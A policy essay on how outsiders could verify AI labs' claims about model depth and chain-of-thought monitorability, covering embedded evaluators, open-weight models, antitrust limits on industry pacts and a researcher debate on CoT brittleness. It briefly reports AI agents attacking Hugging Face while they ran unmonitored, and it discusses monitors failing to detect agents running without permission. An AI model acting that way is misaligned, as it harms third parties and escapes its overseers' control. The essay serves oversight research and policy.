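Architecture is among a lab's most valuable secrets, but Redwood thinks outsiders could verify a company's claims about its model's depth without seeing the architecture. They could interview employees separately and give them a way to report false claims. To hide a deeper model, the company would then need everyone who knew about it to keep quiet. But this is weaker than an inspection, because employees may fear for their jobs or own shares whose value depends on the secret.

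Rivals could learn little about a model's design from the published figure alone. By Redwood's formula, a model with 57 layers and 8,192 numbers per token has a depth of 4,902, almost the same as the 60-layer model with 4,096. Redwood suggests that companies report only an approximate multiple of an open model's depth, which would hide even more. But if a company's figure suddenly rose from 1 to 10, its rivals would learn that it had made recurrence work, which might be the most valuable part of the secret.

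Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, raised a related objection after the reports about Astra. He thinks revealing the methods behind frontier models speeds up the spread of their capabilities, so only an extraordinary public interest would justify disclosure. This is a stronger argument against publishing a design than against telling a few auditors. Redwood accepts that its proposal would reveal some intellectual property but thinks the public interest justifies this.

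A depth figure can also be accurate but misleading. A company might train a shallow model on the output of a deep one, and the shallow model could inherit some of the deep one's dangers. Redwood therefore wants companies to say when they do this.

Monitoring is harder to verify from outside because it depends on how a company uses its models every day. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside the developer and test specific claims, such as that its monitors cover every internal use of its agents and would detect an agent running without permission. The evaluators would also check whether the company can trust the monitors, which it often builds from its own models. Apollo Research, the safety organisation behind the proposal, has announced a pilot with OpenAI. If evaluators had checked whether OpenAI's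 monitors covered every internal use before July, they could have found that the company wasn't running its CoT monitoring on the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

A pilot requires the company's consent, but enforcing a law would require inspectors who could enter without it. Delaney and colleagues recommend that governments start building the means of verification before they decide on a policy. They consider this worthwhile however large the monitorability tax turns out to be.

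### Developers abroad and models anyone can download

A country can set conditions for models sold or used within its borders, but it has little power over what a foreign lab does internally. If Congress passed a law based on Hubinger's proposal, it would bind American labs, while a lab in China could keep using a model that failed the test. If that model let the lab do research faster, the law would put American companies at a competitive disadvantage, on top of the expense of complying.

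Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are easier to check. The developer has to publish enough of the design for people to run the model, so anyone can calculate its depth. According to Redwood, existing AI models can do this calculation reasonably well. Outside researchers can also test the model's monitorability without asking the developer for access.

Enforcement is much harder once a model is public, because users can turn off its written reasoning or train it to reason differently. Recurrent-depth models can let the user choose the number of loops, so a model that its developer ran with four loops per token might run with 40 on someone else's computer. Redwood's proposal partly accounts for this by treating the greatest depth at which a model performs well as useful information, alongside the depth people use in practice.

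Liability would mostly fall on the businesses that use such models, because victims may be unable to identify or sue the developer. That would give a hospital or bank a reason to avoid a foreign model with unreadable reasoning, but it would not stop a criminal from running one. Public purchasing rules have a similar reach. A government could refuse to buy systems above a certain depth, wherever their developers are based, and could check an open model's depth without anyone's cooperation.

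A treaty could go further if the main AI powers agreed to it. Depth would be easier to negotiate than a test, because the parties could agree on the formula in advance and wouldn't have to share secret tests. But each country would still need to know that the others had no deeper model hidden in a data centre, and interviews with employees would be far less convincing in countries where they couldn't speak freely.

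### Can competitors agree on a limit?

If no government acts, the labs could try to solve their coordination problem by agreeing among themselves to keep their models' reasoning readable. Several OpenAI researchers called for such a commitment in September.

A pact between AI companies not to use a cheaper design would be risky under American antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the pact would be an agreement between competitors about how to make their product. Customers could claim that it raised prices and sue for three times their losses. The companies would reply that readable models are safer and that common standards often benefit buyers. A court would probably weigh the pact's effects instead of condemning it automatically, but safety isn't a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's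 ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that low bids led to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety.

Each company could make its own public promise, as OpenAI did in Astra's system card, with less antitrust risk than joining a pact with rivals. The risk grows if the promise depends on rivals making the same one, because that begins to look like an agreement. Companies can also generally lobby together for a law without breaking antitrust rules, even if the law would limit competition. Hubinger's suggestion that labs jointly ask the government to legislate is therefore safer than a pact to follow the rule themselves.

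If Congress imposed a limit, companies would comply because they had to, and the antitrust problem would largely disappear. Congress could also exempt specific agreements on monitorability from antitrust law, but the exemption would have to be narrow, because companies allowed to discuss what they won't build could easily start discussing prices.

### Is the chain of thought too brittle to build rules on?

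OpenAI staff disagree about whether any rule should be based on readable reasoning. Achiam thinks the chain of thought was always too fragile for long-term safety and opposes making its legibility a principle. In Achiam's view, a strategy that depends on a readable chain of thought is certain to fail eventually, and coordinating the whole industry around it would be a serious mistake.

Yo Shavit, of the OpenAI Foundation, replied that a tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it early while it is useful and irreplaceable. Shavit also rejected the claim that the CoT is a fundamentally unsound basis for safety, because researchers, many of them at OpenAI, have developed ways to measure how reliable it is. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, called the CoT "our best current tool for safety & interpretability". Nanda wasn't too worried about a model with twice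 GPT-4's effective depth, but feared that companies would keep adding loops.

Another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, agreed with Achiam that the CoT will stop working at some point and argued that developers must preserve monitorability itself. roon predicted that within a year, monitors that read a network's internals would do at least as well as those that read the CoT. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood doubted that strong interpretability tools would exist so soon. Greenblatt thought internal monitors might outperform CoT monitors within a year, but only because the CoT had lost almost all its value.

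The evidence so far favours Shavit and Nanda in the short term. Investigators could explain the Hugging Face attack because they had the CoT, and Anthropic's interpretability team doesn't yet consider its own tools reliable enough to be the main defence. But Achiam's objection is a good reason not to make keeping the CoT readable a permanent statutory duty. Such a duty could outlast the technique and force companies to maintain text that was no longer very informative.

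Hubinger's test and Redwood's reports would remain useful if the CoT failed as evidence, because both can cover other kinds of evidence. A depth limit is more vulnerable, since its purpose is to keep models dependent on writing out their reasoning. The limit could expire after, say, three years unless the legislature renewed it. Alternatively, greater depth could trigger a review, as Redwood suggests. A company that greatly increased its models' depth would have to let outside experts examine their monitorability, but could keep the design if its monitors still worked. The experts would still be judging a finished model that the company badly wanted to use, so the law would have to give someone other than the company the final decision.
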